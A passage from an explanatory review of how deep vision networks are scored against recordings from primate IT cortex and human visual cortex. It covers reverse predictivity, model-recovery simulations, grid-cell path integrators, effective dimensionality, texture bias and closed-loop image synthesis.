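IT neurons showed the same pattern. Those that the other monkey's neurons predicted best also predicted human behaviour better. This supports the idea that primates share a core set of signals that recognition depends on. It also means that a badly predicted unit may still be brain-like, since one monkey's neurons also predict some of the other's badly.

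*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* reports that, across 162 models, those that shared more dimensions with other models predicted macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74.

### Could too few electrodes cause the asymmetry?

The two directions also differ because the table of units is complete and free of noise, while the 288 sites are a small, noisy sample of IT.

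A network could be a perfect copy of IT and still predict recorded sites far better than those sites predict its units. If its responses varied along 2,000 independent patterns of equal strength, and each site were a random mixture of them, the full layer would predict every site perfectly. But 288 sites could capture at most 288 of the 2,000 patterns, so on average they would explain no more than about 14% of a unit's variance.

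Symmetry in the comparison between monkeys can't rule this out. If researchers recorded 144 sites in each of two identical monkeys, each set would explain about 7% of the variance in the other, and the result would be symmetric because both samples are equally small. How well the monkeys predict each other is more informative. On Majaj and colleagues' recordings, which have only 168 IT sites, a network's thousands of units do about 90% as well as another animal's sites. That would be impossible if IT's responses to these pictures had 2,000 equally strong patterns. A few strong patterns must account for most of the variance, and a hundred or so sites can capture them.

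Sampling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could explain part of it. IT may carry many weak patterns that a small sample misses, and some of the "unique" units may depend on these. Thobani and colleagues leave the effect of sampling on the brain-to-model direction for future work. Researchers can test it by plotting reverse predictivity against the number of sites. More electrodes might close the gap if the curve is still rising at the last site, but not if it flattens well before then. The study's accompanying toolkit, *reverse pred* on PyPI, has a setting for this that draws a different random subset of neurons for each of its 20 fits.

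Differences between networks also suggest that more than sampling is involved, since the electrodes are the same for every network. Mineault points out that adversarially trained networks had higher reverse predictivity than ordinary ones. He suggests that ordinary networks are less constrained than brains and pick up many brittle features that don't help them generalise. He reconciles this with Chen and Bonner's finding that networks and brains share a few universal dimensions by noting that their method mostly registers high-variance patterns. A network could therefore share those patterns with brains and still have many weak patterns of its own. This is plausible, but IT may also have many weak patterns, and a few hundred noisy sites would be most likely to miss those.

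Researchers have drawn different conclusions about what this means for the networks as models. In York University's account, Kar says that networks that fail the reverse test don't really serve as good hypotheses about the brain. In the abstract of a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec says they remain the strongest mechanistic hypotheses available.

### Raising the reverse score

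In the same abstract, Muzellec reports that larger networks and better performance on a single task raised forward predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity. Training a network on several behaviourally meaningful objectives could improve both.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to raise the reverse score by changing how a layer spreads its variance. They trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, without labels on 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. If one ranks the layer's patterns of activation by strength, the variance of the i-th pattern falls roughly as

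λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

With α = 1, the tenth pattern has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 1.5 it has about a thirtieth, so a larger α means lower effective dimensionality. Kostousov and colleagues added a penalty that pushed α towards a chosen value in one late layer, then scored the layer against the responses of 168 IT sites to 3,200 pictures.

In the networks with the largest α, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%. They also computed a combined score that Muzellec and Kar had introduced, which is low if either direction is low:

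combined score = 2FR / (F + R)

where F is forward and R is reverse predictivity. It rose from about 20% to 31%.

The published figures imply that forward predictivity fell by more than the modest amount described in the abstract. A reverse predictivity of 12% and a combined score of 20% imply a forward predictivity of about 60%, though rounding allows anything from the mid-40s upwards. A reverse predictivity of 29% and a combined score of 31% imply a forward predictivity of about 33%. Among the fifth of units that the sites predicted best, reverse predictivity reached 45% while forward predictivity fell to 37%. The two directions became more nearly equal partly because the network got worse at predicting neurons.

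The gain in reverse predictivity also continued past α ≈ 1, the value that earlier work had found in visual cortex. We would expect the gain to stop near there if it came from the network becoming more like cortex. A simpler explanation is that a layer with fewer strong patterns is easier to predict from 168 sites, whatever those patterns are. Kostousov and colleagues do not treat α as the only cause, since the strength of the penalty affected forward predictivity even among networks with similar α. They also tested only one design, one layer and one set of recordings. Their experiment shows that a network can score better in reverse without becoming a better model of IT, so a rise in reverse predictivity is stronger evidence of similarity to IT when forward predictivity does not fall.

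## Can a network with the wrong mechanism still get a high score?

Recordings from a monkey can't show whether the network that predicts them best has the right mechanism, because nobody fully knows the monkey's mechanism. Researchers can get around this with a test called model recovery, in which an artificial network takes the brain's place. They record some of its units as if they were neurons and score several candidate networks against those recordings, including one with the same design as the stand-in. If the scoring method can identify mechanisms, that candidate should score highest.

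### A known network in place of the brain

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this in *System Identification of Neural Systems* because very different networks score almost alike on real recordings. Across 15 networks, scores on Brain-Score's data had a standard deviation of only 0.016 in IT and 0.023 in V4. Scores differed clearly only in V1, where the highest-scoring networks had a first stage built to imitate V1.

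Six networks served in turn as the stand-in, and all six were also candidates. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional. CORnet-S is recurrent, so some of its signals loop back through the same layers. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, which uses an operation called attention to determine which patches of the picture to combine. MLP-Mixer-B/16 mixes information across patches without convolution or attention. When the same network filled both roles, the two versions were trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, except that the two MLP-Mixers were exact copies.

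Han and colleagues showed the networks 3,200 of the rendered object pictures that the monkeys had seen and recorded 3,000 units from each layer of the stand-in. They then used ridge regression to predict those units from every layer of every candidate and kept each candidate's best layer. The conditions were much more favorable than in a real experiment, because the recordings had no noise and the candidates included the correct design. Electrodes also sample a much smaller fraction of the brain. Han and colleagues roughly estimate that equivalent coverage of a network would be between 1 and 200 units per layer.

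The right design had the highest median score in most layers, but a wrong design scored highest in several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, CORnet-S best predicted some layers of ResNet18, so a neuroscientist with only these scores would have inferred recurrent connections in a network that has none. In other layers, the right design did not score statistically significantly higher than the others.

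CKA, which fits no weights, ranked the right design first for all six stand-ins. Some wrong designs scored nearly as high, even when the right candidate was an exact copy of the stand-in. The margin grew much larger when Han and colleagues used all of the stand-in's units instead of a sample of 3,000, so recording more neurons should make this kind of comparison more reliable.

The choice of pictures mattered too. To measure how clearly the right design stood out, Han and colleagues computed an identifiability index:

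index = (s − m) / (s + m)

where s is the score of the right design and m is the average score of the wrong ones. If the right design scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2 / 1.4, or about 0.14. Pictures of textures and noise, which Brain-Score used for V1 and V2, gave a lower index than object pictures or photographs for every stand-in, even in the early layers. That set had only 135 pictures, though, while the others had at least 3,000, so its small size may explain part of the difference. Photographs collected from the web worked as well as ImageNet photographs, and often better, although the networks had trained on ImageNet.

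No candidate is likely to match the brain in every detail, so a more realistic question is whether the scores can identify a broad type of design. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision transformers, none of which had the exact design of the network standing in for the brain. The table gives the number of layers in that network for which the two families' scores did not differ significantly.

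| Stand-in | Regression | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 3 | 1 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 6 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 1 | 7 |

CKA had identified exact designs better than regression, but it did worse here. Even where the family averages differed, the scores of individual networks overlapped. A researcher who tested one network of each type could easily have picked the wrong family.

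Han and colleagues also noticed that AlexNet predicts brain recordings about as well as it predicts a second AlexNet. One possible reason is that the brain recordings come from multi-unit sites, which seem to be easier to predict than single cells. Whatever the reason, a network with exactly the right design might score no higher on Brain-Score than existing networks.

### The same test on human judgements

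Real data always contain noise, but Han and colleagues' test had none. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise, but they studied behaviour, not neurons. Their data came from an online task in which people saw three photographs of objects and chose the odd one out. The full dataset has 4.7 million choices about 1,854 photographs.

A network can do this task if one measures how similar its activations are for each pair of pictures. Avitan and Golan first multiplied the activations by a table of fitted weights, then took the similarity S of two pictures as the sum of the products of their transformed activations. For pictures a, b and c, the predicted chance that a person picks a is

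P(a) = e^(S_bc/T) / (e^(S_ab/T) + e^(S_ac/T) + e^(S_bc/T))

so a is the likely choice when b and c resemble each other. If S_bc is 2, S_ab is 1, S_ac is 0 and T is 1, the chance is about 67%. A larger T makes the choices more random. Avitan and Golan set T separately for each network so that its simulated choices were as inconsistent as people's, who agree with the majority of other participants 67.8% of the time.

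They fitted 20 networks to the human choices in this way, then used each network in turn to generate artificial choices in place of the human participants. Each time, they refitted all 20 networks to the artificial choices and tested them on choices about new pictures. Picking a network at random would identify the one that generated the choices 5% of the time. That network predicted the new choices best in fewer than 20% of the simulations with a few thousand training choices, fewer than half with 100,000, and fewer than 80% even with 4.2 million.

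The errors were systematic. A network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions often scored highest when another network had produced the choices. Giving every network the same number of fitted weights did not help. The problem also extended beyond near-identical networks. With 30 candidates, the simulations identified the type of training (with labels, without labels, or with captions) only 73.7% of the time.

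Fitting seems to cause much of the confusion between networks. Networks whose similarities were initially far from human ones changed a great deal when Avitan and Golan fitted them to human data, and they were among the hardest to recover. Fitting had removed much of what made them distinctive before they generated any choices.

Avitan and Golan then varied how much fitting they allowed. For a layer of 2,048 units, the options range from leaving the activations unchanged, to fitting one weight per unit, to fitting a full table of about 4.2 million weights. The fit to human responses improved with each increase in the number of weights, but identification of the right network got worse. With the full table, several networks came close to the highest accuracy possible given how inconsistent human responses are, and none was significantly ahead of the others.

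The effect may not be the same size in neural recordings. An odd-one-out choice has three possible outcomes, while a neural response is a list of continuous numbers from many sites. Avitan and Golan say their results can't show how severe the trade-off is for neural data, and that finding out would take simulations with realistic neural noise.

### A near-perfect score for doubtful models

In simulations, a model with the wrong mechanism can outscore one with the right mechanism. Testing whether this happens with real brains requires an area whose neurons have a well-known property that the score doesn't measure. The best example comes from outside vision, in the grid cells of the mammalian medial entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular lattice. Grid cells probably help an animal keep track of its position from its own movements,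 a process called path integration.

Several groups reported that networks trained on path integration develop grid cells by themselves. Some of these networks also explained nearly 100% of the variance in mouse recordings that recordings from other mice could explain. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to check where the grid cells came from. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few contained even one unit with a clear grid pattern.

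The grids appeared when the researchers trained each of the network's output units to be active around one spot in the room and suppressed in a ring around it. The outputs were meant to represent place cells, neurons that fire at particular locations, but real place cells have no such ring. When the researchers instead trained each output to have several active spots, and varied the spots' sizes, as in real place cells, the networks tracked position just as well but the grids disappeared.

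The grids that did appear also lacked the range of spacings found in rodents. A rodent has several groups of grid cells, and the lattice spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one group to the next. Almost every network had a single spacing, and the researchers' choice of target width determined it.

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied that grid cells appear robustly in exactly the conditions where their earlier theory predicts them. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that the theory is about the pattern in the training targets, since networks that receive no information about movement can develop grids from the same targets. They also found that networks trained under the conditions the theory identifies as favourable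 developed grids only some of the time.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), who were not part of this exchange, support some of the criticism in their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They consider the unrealistic targets a much more serious problem than the need for finely tuned settings, since the brain could simply use those settings. But they conclude that grid cells do serve path integration, and that models combining it with an efficient code for position and biological limits on firing can produce several groups of grid cells. The dispute shows that a good regression score was poor evidence that these particular networks had the right parts, but it doesn't refute the idea that the task shapes the neurons.

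Such a mismatch is possible because a weighted sum of many units without a lattice can produce a response that has one. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suspected that the best networks scored well because their responses varied along many independent directions, giving a regression more of them to combine, but they called their evidence preliminary. They had no access to the code behind the published scores, so they compared those scores with networks they trained themselves. The opinion piece *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?* cites the case as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

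Cloos, Cueva and colleagues (2024) took recordings from five experiments on monkeys and adjusted artificial data to resemble them as closely as possible by a given measure. Regression and CKA both gave high scores to data that failed to encode the variables the monkeys needed for their task. Procrustes distance, which allows one table to be rotated onto the other and then measures the remaining difference, did not behave this way. The results show that a high score on regression or CKA doesn't guarantee that the data encode the information the animal uses. They don't show how often such failures occur in practice, because no trained network was involved.

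### Equal scores, different predictions

Two networks with the same score may predict different parts of the brain's response. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in fMRI recordings of visual areas V1 to V4. The recordings came from eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs at least three times.

In an area with 500 voxels, every photograph produces a list of 500 numbers. Nakamura and colleagues split the repeats into two halves, predicted one half from the other, and found the patterns across voxels that came back reliably. On average, the three most reliable patterns carried 88.6% of the total weight, where a pattern's weight reflects how consistently it returned. For each network, they then measured how much of each pattern lay within the range of patterns that the network's predictions could form. The result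 is a recovery profile:

coverage of the first k patterns = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of pattern j and cⱼ is the share of it that the network's predictions can form, from 0 to 1. If two patterns have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a network that recovers the first fully and the second not at all gets 0.7. One that recovers 90% of both gets 0.9.

They compared trained networks with untrained copies that had random weights. In 29 pairs, the two versions predicted the brain almost equally well, with correlations within 0.01 of each other. In 23 of these pairs, the recovery profiles differed more than they did in 90% of equally accurate pairs of human brains. The trained network had higher coverage in 21 of them.

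A network can have high coverage without predicting each pattern accurately, partly because its predictions may contain the right pattern but get its strength wrong for many photographs. The study also stops at V4, so it provides no evidence about IT, where training usually matters more.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, used the relations between brain areas to distinguish networks with similar scores. They compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched three-second videos. For most areas, several networks were statistically tied for best, despite differences in design, training data and objective. When measured by regression, the best networks matched a person's brain at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every area.

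Höfling and colleagues then compared each visual area in one person with every visual area in another. This gave each area a characteristic list of scores, which was very similar from person to person. A network layer that models V1 should produce the same list as V1, matching V1 well and later areas less well, because V1's features are simpler than theirs.

Suppose that V1 in one brain scores 1.0 with V1, 0.6 with V4 and 0.2 with a face area in another brain. A network layer that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 with the same three areas looks like an excellent model of V1, but its three scores correlate with those of the first brain's V1 at −0.33. In the actual data, every network's patterns of scores across areas were less brain-like than another person's. The V-JEPA 2 networks, which learn from video without labels and had the highest overall scores, did poorly on this test in most areas.

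The test is limited because a correlation ignores the size of the differences between scores. A layer scoring 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 would get a perfect 1 in the example, although it hardly distinguishes V1 from the face area. Passing would therefore be weaker evidence for a network than failing is against it. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network can predict an area well without being a good model of the computation there.

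### What a score can rule out

A flexible regression can combine a network's features in thousands of ways to fit the neurons, so a network that still predicts badly probably lacks features that the neurons have. This made the low scores of HMAX and the V1-like model in IT informative in 2014. The same flexibility makes a high score less informative, because many wrong networks can reach it too. Comparing scores therefore helps to exclude networks that score well below the best one, but it doesn't identify the right network among those with similar scores.

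It is safer to keep a shortlist of high-scoring networks than to discard all but the winner. In Avitan and Golan's largest simulations, 4 of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second even when they had generated the choices themselves. Those simulations also always included the right network. In a real comparison no candidate is the brain, so the winner may only be the least wrong of the candidates.

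Defenders of the method can argue that better tests would restore some of the lost power, and the evidence partly supports them. Han and colleagues got clearer answers with natural pictures and with more recorded units. Avitan and Golan cite earlier work in which RSA without fitted weights correctly told cortical areas apart in realistic, noisy recordings. They recommend choosing pictures on which the candidates disagree, testing on pictures unlike those used for fitting, and constraining the fit, for example by keeping the transformed activations from going negative so that features can't cancel each other out.

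Stricter maps have drawbacks, however. One-to-one matching fails even between two animals, and CKA, which allows no fitting, was worse than regression at telling convolutional networks from transformers. Thobani and colleagues propose inter-animal transforms to try to find the right degree of strictness.

Some differences in mechanism may need a separate experiment. Han and colleagues give the example of two networks, one whose units each receive input from the whole picture and one whose units each receive input from a small patch. A researcher could show two stimuli far apart and check whether one changes a neuron's response to the other, instead of comparing how well the networks predict responses to thousands of photographs. Han and colleagues also argue that a network whose wiring contradicts the anatomy is wrong however well it predicts, and that anatomists may have to establish this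 with little help from the scores.

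## Which properties of the images and the features produce the score?

Networks with quite different designs reach similar scores, so the scores probably come largely from something the networks share. This might be a property of their features, since some layers give a regression a wider range of features to combine when predicting a neuron's responses. The images might also contribute, since a background or texture can affect both the neuron and the network.

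### How many patterns a layer offers

A layer of 4,096 units rarely varies in 4,096 independent ways, because many units rise and fall together from picture to picture. Principal component analysis finds the independent patterns of activation and the variance λᵢ of each one. The usual estimate of effective dimensionality is the participation ratio:

ED = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If a layer has four patterns with variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1, its effective dimensionality is 10² / 52, or about 1.9. If each pattern has a variance of 2.5, it is 4, and if one pattern has all the variance, it is 1. Effective dimensionality also depends on the images, since a set that contains only cars would leave many patterns with little variance.

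In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (2024), Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found that networks with higher effective dimensionality tended to predict visual cortex better. Kostousov and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this: a layer got worse at predicting IT sites when they concentrated its variance in fewer patterns. But in Conwell and colleagues' larger comparison, effective dimensionality alone did not robustly predict how well a network matched higher visual areas.

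*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) helps to explain how both results can hold. The theory splits a regression's prediction error into one part for each pattern in the features. If we leave out noise in the recordings, the share of a neuron's variance that ridge regression fails to predict for new pictures is approximately

error = Σ aᵢ × [κ / (κ + nλᵢ)]² / (1 − γ)

where aᵢ is the share of the neuron's variance that follows pattern i, and n is the number of fitting pictures. κ is the ridge penalty α plus an extra amount that grows when there are too few pictures to pin down all the patterns. γ lies between 0 and 1 and also depends on how many patterns there are per picture. With many more pictures than patterns, κ is close to α and γ is close to 0.

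The table applies this simpler case to two made-up layers with the same total variance, using 100 fitting pictures and a penalty of 100.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of the three patterns | 9, 0.9, 0.1 | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 |
| Effective dimensionality | 1.2 | 3 |
| Error for a neuron that follows only the first pattern | 1% | 5% |
| Error for a neuron that follows all three equally | 37% | 5% |

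Layer B does far better for the second neuron because layer A's weaker patterns vary too little for the regression to use them, while A does slightly better for the first neuron. High dimensionality therefore helps when a neuron's responses depend on many patterns, but the benefit also depends on which patterns those are. Fitting on more pictures also helps. With 10,000 pictures, the regression would miss less than 1% of even layer A's weakest pattern, which is consistent with Gokce and colleagues' finding that scores keep rising as researchers add pictures.

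Two networks can contain the same patterns, yet one can score higher because its variance is spread in a way that suits the regression. This is mainly a problem for comparing networks. It matters less for the claim that networks and brains share something, because a regression can't predict a neuron's responses to new images from patterns unrelated to the neuron, however the variance is spread.

### The patterns that different networks share

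Chen and Bonner examined more than 200,000 patterns from networks that differed in their starting weights, design or training task. They measured a pattern's universality by how well the activations of other networks predicted it, taking the median correlation over those networks. They measured its similarity to the brain by how well fMRI responses to 872 photographs predicted it, averaged over eight people. Like reverse predictivity, this comparison uses brain responses to predict network activations.

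Most patterns scored close to zero on both measures, while a small group scored high on both. The rank correlation between universality and brain similarity was 0.61 for networks with different starting weights, 0.65 for different designs and 0.68 for different tasks. High-variance patterns might score high on both measures just because of their variance, so Chen and Bonner also held each pattern's variance rank constant. The correlations fell to 0.29, 0.40 and 0.32, so variance explains a good part of the link, but not all of it.

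Very few patterns matched the brain well but were missing from other networks. A brain-like feature produced by one particular design or training task should have been among them. Untrained networks also shared patterns with one another, but brain responses predicted those patterns much less well, so learning matters even if the exact task matters less. The 100 most universal patterns in a late layer grouped photographs by meaning, with clusters for people, sports, animals and food. Their similarity structure correlated at 0.37 with that of the photographs' captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal patterns.

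When Chen and Bonner cut networks down to their ten or even five most universal patterns, the RSA scores were slightly higher than those of the full networks. Part of the reason is that RSA gives more weight to patterns with more variance. The distance between two pictures adds up their differences along every pattern, and those differences are largest along the patterns with the most variance. CKA gives these patterns even more weight, because it multiplies similarities and so in effect squares each pattern's variance.

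Suppose a layer has 1,000 patterns whose variances fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The ten strongest account for only 39% of the variance, but a copy of the layer that keeps just those ten has a CKA score of 0.97 against the original. Removing the other 990 patterns would therefore barely change the score on a measure like this, whether or not the brain has them too.

*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found some evidence that brains also share many weaker dimensions of fMRI response, far beyond the few strongest. In one person's V1, the strongest few seemed to pick out aeroplanes and trains, flowers in vases, or clock towers, though the researchers think simple properties such as edge orientation explain this. Much weaker dimensions, such as the 256th and the 1,024th, showed no pattern that a person could name.

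*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, which split networks' activations into dimensions by a different method, also makes the shared core look less dominant. The dimensions specific to one network mostly captured low-level visual properties, but they contributed as much as the universal ones to each network's similarity structure. The number of universal dimensions also depended somewhat on training. Networks from Taskonomy, a family in which each network learns a different visual task, had few of them, though those trained on tasks about meaning had more than those trained on geometric tasks.

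The shared dimensions are a real similarity between networks and brains, but they weaken the goal-driven argument. If networks trained to solve jigsaw puzzles or detect rotated photographs develop much the same brain-like patterns as networks trained to label objects, a good match is poor evidence that evolution shaped IT for object recognition in particular.

A broader idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, holds that networks trained on large and varied data converge on one representation because they all learn about the same world. Mineault notes that its proponents suggested in 2024 that the brain's visual representations are another example of this convergence. Chen and Bonner consider two explanations that the scores can't distinguish. Networks may learn the real causes of an image, such as objects and materials, which is similar to the Platonic hypothesis, or the shared patterns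 may simply be an efficient way to encode natural images.

### Backgrounds, pose and position

Majaj and colleagues placed each object on a random background so that the background would give no clue to what the object was. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) used recordings from that experiment to test whether networks predict IT from the objects or from the backgrounds.

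They fitted the usual regression with Brain-Score's code and held out 168 pairs of pictures for the test. The two pictures in a pair showed the same object from the same viewpoint on different backgrounds. In the control condition, the network received the picture that the monkey had seen, and in the swap condition it received the other picture in the pair. The swap cut the share of variance that the four networks explained by more than half, though it should have made little difference if predictions depended only on the object.

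Malhotra and Bowers conclude that the score doesn't measure the ability to recognise objects despite changes in pose, setting and lighting, which it is meant to measure in Brain-Score. Their result supports that conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence that networks and IT differ, because a perfect copy of IT would also do badly in the swap condition if IT sites respond to backgrounds.

Suppose that 70% of a site's variance depends on the object and 30% depends independently on the background. If a perfect model of the site is shown the right object on the wrong background, it predicts the object part correctly, but its background part is unrelated to the site's. Its prediction correlates with the site's response at 0.7, so it explains 0.7², or 49%, of the variance. A modest response to backgrounds would therefore roughly halve a perfect model's score. Using one monkey's responses to predict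 the other's in the same two conditions would show how much of the drop is due to IT itself.

Because the backgrounds were random, they could raise the networks' scores only if the sites responded to them too. Human visual cortex also seems to respond to backgrounds. *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural networks care deeply about object background* (2023) compared four network designs with EEG recordings from 62 people categorising objects, and found that backgrounds strongly affect both the networks and the EEG responses.

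An area that serves object recognition might be expected to discard the background and the object's pose. IT doesn't have to, because it can keep such information in directions of its activity that don't interfere with the object's identity. This arrangement is called factorisation, and the contrast is with invariance, where the response doesn't change at all when the pose or background does. For pose, the measure is

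factorisation = 1 − (variance due to pose in the directions that other properties use) / (total variance due to pose)

If turning an object produces a variance of 10 in the features, and 2 of that lies in the directions along which identity, background and lighting also change the features, factorisation is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A simple classifier can then identify the object with little interference from its pose, and another can decode the pose.

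In monkeys, both factorisation and invariance increase from V4 to IT. Networks with more factorised features tend to better predict monkey neurons, human fMRI responses and the behaviour of both species. Invariance to background and lighting also correlates with a better match, but invariance to pose and viewpoint doesn't. Factorisation and recognition accuracy together predict a network's match to the brain better than accuracy alone, so the link with factorisation isn't just a by-product of accuracy. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether training a network to factorise would make it a better model. But it suggests that networks share with IT a good deal of information that isn't needed to label an object.

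Networks and IT treat an object's position differently, and the standard scores do not capture this difference. Kar (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position…*, used the motion aftereffect, an illusion in which watching movement for a while makes an object seem displaced although its image on the retina does not move. The position decoded from macaque IT recordings shifted in the same way as people's reports. Standard feedforward networks, recurrent networks and networks trained on video all encoded position accurately but showed no such shift.

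When Kar changed the networks' features the way adaptation changes IT responses, the features produced similar shifts. So the networks had the position information but lacked the effect of recent history on it. Most of the recordings behind the well-known scores can't reveal this gap, because they are averaged over many brief showings of still pictures. The result shows a limit to the similarity between networks and IT, but it doesn't weaken the case that they share information about position in a single image.

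### Texture or global form

People recognise objects mainly by shape, the arrangement of an object's outline and parts, while many networks rely more on texture, meaning small-scale patterns such as fur or brickwork. Shape and texture usually go together in photographs, so a network could use texture to predict the activity of a neuron that responds to shape.

Engineers can capture texture with a network's own filters. For filters j and k, they multiply the two activations at each position in the image and average the products:

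Gⱼₖ = average over positions of (Fⱼ × Fₖ)

If filter j detects vertical edges and filter k detects red, Gⱼₖ is large when red vertical edges occur anywhere in the image. Because Gⱼₖ does not depend on position, the full table of these values describes texture without global form. A program can adjust a random image until its table matches that of a photograph.

In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) made texture versions of 200 photographs with a method of this kind. They recorded EEG from 57 people who viewed the originals, the textures, and the objects cut out from their backgrounds. They then fitted a regression that used the activations of five network designs to predict how much the EEG responses to each pair of pictures differed. They tested the regression on 15 people and 100 pictures they had held out.

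When people viewed the original photographs, network features from those photographs predicted their EEG responses only marginally better than features from the textures, which contain no recognisable objects. The match was closest when people viewed the textures. Loke and colleagues conclude that networks predict brain responses largely because both are sensitive to texture.

The result applies to EEG, which combines the activity of many areas at the scalp, so it doesn't settle what produces the scores in IT. Loke and colleagues also limited the textures to the small patches that units in VGG-19's first layer cover, and the score may partly reflect simple properties that the two versions share, such as colour and fine detail. But work on the occipitotemporal cortex, where the higher visual areas lie, gave a similar result. Texture explained the predictive power of Krizhevsky's network there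 better than an object's outer contour did.

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) argues more broadly that networks align with human vision because both represent texture-like features. It starts from the fact that networks that recognise objects better don't reliably predict neural responses better. Shared texture would explain this, because getting better at recognising objects by shape would not improve a network's match to the texture-like features it shares with the brain.

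*Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* addresses the same puzzle but attributes the match to the processes that separate an object from its surroundings. The two explanations may overlap, since texture often changes at an object's border.

*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* tested whether networks whose texture tables better capture human perception of textures also score higher on Brain-Score, and found no connection across many networks. This makes the simplest form of the texture account harder to accept, because if a shared sensitivity to texture explained why some networks score higher than others, the two measures should rise together. Sensitivity to texture could still explain the part of the score that nearly all networks reach.

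What the neurons respond to also matters. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a bias towards texture in macaque IT, recorded with new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. If that holds generally, a network that predicts IT through texture is matching a real property of IT. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026) suggests that one neuron may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, perhaps because it prefers a feature that is smaller than an object and recurs in all three.

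The texture results therefore do little to weaken the claim that networks and brains share features, but they do weaken the case for treating a good score as evidence that the two recognise objects in the same way. People recognise objects by shape, so if the networks match only texture signals, the match leaves out much of what human recognition depends on.

### Test pictures that resemble the fitting pictures

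The way researchers split the pictures into fitting and test sets can raise a score without any change in the network. If they randomly split the recordings of 64 objects, for example, every object appears in both sets. Suppose that 30% of a site's explainable variance consists of differences between its average responses to the 64 objects. A table like the one in Yamins and colleagues' category observer, but with a column for each object instead of each category, would then predict that 30% without any visual features, but it would predict none of the variance between objects that were missing from the fitting set.

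The category observer did predict some of the variance in IT, so the worry is real. The same problem affects collections of ordinary photographs. Because of the clusters that Chen and Bonner found, a random split will put people, sports, animals and food on both sides. A few patterns that separate these groups can then account for a good part of the score.

A stricter test leaves out whole categories when fitting the map, as Yamins and colleagues did in part of their population analysis. Success is strong evidence that a network shares features with IT, because the map can't rely on category averages learned from the fitting images. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network can have the right features even when the fitting images contain no information about how to weight one of them. Suppose a neuron responds as f₁ + f₂, and a network has one unit for each feature. If f₂ varies among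 faces but is always zero for cars, a regression fitted on cars gives the second unit no weight. If f₁ and f₂ vary equally and independently among faces, the regression's predictions for faces correlate with the neuron's responses at only 0.71.

A network that represents only texture can also predict a neuron that responds to shape, if shape and texture vary together in the pictures used for fitting. It will keep doing so until a test picture separates the two. Malhotra and Bowers think such hidden correlations are likely in any collection of complex images. Using many photographs doesn't remove a correlation that holds throughout the collection.

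In a preliminary check on part of this problem, Chen and Bonner compared networks trained on different kinds of photographs (single objects, busy scenes, faces or places). The networks still shared some patterns, and these were again the ones that best matched the brain, so the shared patterns don't depend on one set of training pictures. The check used only natural photographs, and Chen and Bonner leave open whether the patterns would also hold for drawings.

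As with the swapped backgrounds, a second animal provides the fairest comparison. Researchers could fit two maps to the first monkey's neurons, one from a network and one from a second monkey's neurons, using the same categories, and then test both on categories left out of the fitting. If both maps failed equally, the cause would probably be the images used for fitting. If only the network's map failed, the network would probably lack something that the two monkeys share.

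## Do the predictions hold for images designed to test them?

In photographs, features such as shape and texture usually occur together, so an encoding model can predict a neuron's response while relying on a feature the neuron ignores. To check for this, researchers can use the model to work out which changes to a picture should raise or lower the neuron's response, make those changes, and show the new picture to the animal. If the model relies on the wrong feature, the neuron won't respond as predicted.

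### The closed loop

On the first day, researchers record how a site in an animal's visual cortex responds to hundreds or thousands of pictures, and fit a model that predicts those responses from a network's features. Overnight, a program alters other pictures until the model predicts the response the researchers want. On the second day, they show the altered pictures to the same animal and compare the measured responses with the predicted ones. This is called a closed loop because the first day's recordings determine the pictures shown on the second.

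The program alters a picture in much the same way as it trains a network. In training, it keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights. Here it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels:

new pixel = old pixel + η × (slope of the predicted response with respect to that pixel)

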